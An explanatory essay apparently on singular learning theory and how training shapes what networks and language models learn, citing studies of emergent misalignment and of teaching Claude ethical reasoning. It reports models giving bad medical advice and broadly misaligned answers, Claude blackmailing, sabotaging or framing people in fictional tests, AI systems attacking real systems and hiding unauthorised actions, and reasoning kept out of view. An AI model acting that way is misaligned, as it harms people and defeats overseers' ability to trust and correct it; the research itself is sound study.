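The networks switched from colour to shape, and from shape to the patterns, at close to the predicted sizes. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Making colour less reliable made the switch happen earlier, and adding patterns delayed it. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

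This is the best evidence so far that a description-length calculation can predict which feature a network will use. But the complexity measure comes from training the same kind of network by gradient descent, so the experiment shows that how fast networks learn each feature separately predicts which one they use when both are present. It doesn't show that the posterior would favor the same feature, and Marty and colleagues did not estimate LLCs. Their networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and real features are rarely so easy to separate.

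In the version with the patterns, the networks relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, they moved to a solution that was more accurate on the training distribution but would fail in a new environment with unfamiliar patterns. More data rules out a shortcut only if the shortcut has a higher loss than the intended solution, and it makes an unintended solution more likely if that solution fits the training data better.

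### Agents that shape their own data

A reinforcement learning agent receives rewards instead of correct answers. To define a posterior for it, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* replaces the probability of the data with e^(−n × regret), so policies with high regret lose weight exponentially as n grows.

The trajectories may come from earlier versions of the agent, so the paper reweights them. If a candidate policy is twice as likely to take the actions in a trajectory as the policy that collected it, that trajectory counts double. The environment's probabilities cancel in this ratio, so the calculation doesn't require a model of the environment. With these changes, Watanabe's formula holds with regret in place of loss.

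The theorem assumes that no trajectory earns more than the best expected return from its starting point, which excludes most games of chance. It also assumes that the trajectories are independent given the policies that collected them. This allows for data from a changing agent, but leaves out how each new policy in real training depends on earlier trajectories.

The experiments used the cheese maze from the previous section, with 14 or 15 agents in each of twelve training set-ups. For 25 agents trained in one of these set-ups, the LLC estimates averaged 28 (standard deviation 6) for wandering, 126 (47) for heading to the corner and 329 (85) for seeking the cheese. The increases were therefore clear despite the variation between agents.

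When the researchers placed the cheese at random more often and gave distant rewards more weight, some runs skipped the simpler goal of reaching the corner and went straight from wandering to seeking cheese. The corner-seeking policy never appeared in the runs with 60% or 70% random placement and a discount rate of 0.99, at which each step of delay reduced the reward's value by only 1%.

The LLC also fell gradually during the last phase while the policy hardly changed. So the same behaviour can have different LLCs in different networks, and even in one network at different times. Comparing two goals by their LLCs therefore requires choosing which implementation of each to use.

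These estimates come closest to comparing two goals, but the goals differ in regret. No one seems to have made such a measurement for goals that fit the training data equally well, although *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* points out that researchers can estimate a trained agent's LLC on a different mix of levels from the one it trained on.

### Why bad medical advice spreads

Experiments on language models give more evidence about motivations, although they don't measure the LLC. A chat model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow domain often starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This is surprising because a much narrower change would also fit the training data.

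*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, investigates why fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data can make a model generally misaligned. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Mixing in good advice from other domains did not separate the two behaviours. The model became generally misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad. When they diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

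Penalising any change in the model's answers outside medicine worked best. The model then gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Training repeatedly on very few examples could also produce a narrowly misaligned model, but it gave bad medical advice much less often. The researchers therefore used the penalty to make narrow solutions that they could compare with general ones. They made such pairs with three kinds of adapter. An adapter is a small set of trainable numbers added to a frozen model. The simplest kind was a steering vector, a single list of numbers added to the activations of one layer.

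| Test | Result | Closest part of the free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the bad medical advice | Lower for the general solution | The loss term, nL |
| Size (norm) of the adapter at its best scale | Usually smaller for the general solution | The prior, in the bounded term |
| Increase in loss after adding noise | Smaller for the general solution | The width of the basin at one scale |
| Further training without the penalty | The narrow solution turns into the general one | None directly |

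All of these results favour the general solution, but none of them measures λ. With enough data, the difference in loss alone would be enough to explain the outcome. The general solution is then both more accurate and simpler, so the model doesn't trade accuracy for simplicity as it does in the crossover formula.

A smaller adapter has an advantage under a Bayesian prior that favours small weights. That advantage stays fixed as the data accumulate, while a difference in λ becomes more important.

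Robustness to noise comes closest to λ, since both concern how far the weights can move before the loss rises. But λ describes how the volume of good weights shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens, which can't be determined from a single basin width. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction around both steering vectors, both have a λ of half the number of entries, even if one basin is ten times as narrow as the other. The difference in width changes only the bounded term of the free energy.

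The noise test may also repeat part of the result about adapter size. The test replaces a fraction of the adapter with a random vector orthogonal to it. If the noise scales with the adapter, doubling the adapter's size doubles the perturbation, and the loss rises four times as much for the same curvature.

The last test in the table has a more basic problem, which is that the LLC is defined at a local minimum. The narrow solution probably isn't one once the penalty is removed, since further training moves the network away from it. Researchers could still estimate the posterior probability of a region of narrow solutions, but they would have to choose the region's boundary.

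It is not yet known why the general solution has the lower loss. In the comments on the update, one of the researchers suggested that a narrowly misaligned model needs an internal test for whether a question is medical, and that this test sometimes fails. Rare failures can raise the average loss substantially. Suppose the narrow model gives the expected word a probability of 0.6 in 95% of cases but only 0.001 in the other 5%. Its average loss is 0.83 nats, while a model that always gives the word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. A commenter objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. The researchers had not yet tested the explanation.

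Another commenter pointed out that the researchers could generate the whole dataset with a short instruction asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write subtly harmful answers. A change of personality may be the shortest description of such data, and adding "but only in medicine" makes it longer. On this view, broad misalignment is the simple unintended solution that the simplicity argument predicts. But it differs from scheming because the model misbehaves openly in training and is rewarded for it.

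*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. A basin that looks stable with one dataset may therefore owe some of its stability to how the examples are written.

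### When good values spread and when they stay narrow

Results from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggest that good behaviour often spreads less easily than bad behaviour. If broad changes were always simpler than narrow ones, it should spread just as easily. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional tests in which a model can achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

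The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations in which the assistant never took the unethical option, but the rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with larger datasets of this kind. However, training directly on similar situations did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits covering other kinds of situations.

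Training on a different dataset generalised further. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The assistant never faces the dilemma itself and has no tools to act with, yet 3 million tokens of this data reduced misbehaviour in the tests as much as a dataset 28 times as large, made of situations similar to the tests. The model also did better in the audits. These results depended on the quality of the answers. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

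Description length may explain the difference, though nobody has tested this. A model that already declines to misbehave 78% of the time has a loss of only about 0.25 nats on that choice, so examples of the choice alone put little pressure on it to change. Explanations contain many more words, and a model that has learned the underlying principle can predict them better across many different dilemmas. Bad medical advice also differs greatly from what a chat model normally writes, so a broad change of character would improve prediction enough to outweigh the added description length.

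Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training doesn't cover a situation. In the sabotage test, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers then trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

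Pretraining acts here much like the prior in the toy coin example, where the data could not distinguish the two goals. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence. They trained models first on documents discussing a specification of the model's intended behaviour, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed.

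Two models with the same architecture and fine-tuning data have the same fine-tuning loss at every setting of the weights. Each candidate solution therefore has the same loss and the same LLC for both models, so neither quantity can explain why the models adopted different values. The difference must come from where fine-tuning started. A Bayesian analysis could include the earlier documents as data or as part of the prior, but an LLC estimated on the fine-tuning data alone would not reflect them.

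Developers would like to know in advance how training will shape a model's values. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on present-day safety work. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. A model's motives are also becoming harder to infer from its written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the team is putting more effort into methods that inspect a model's internal activations.
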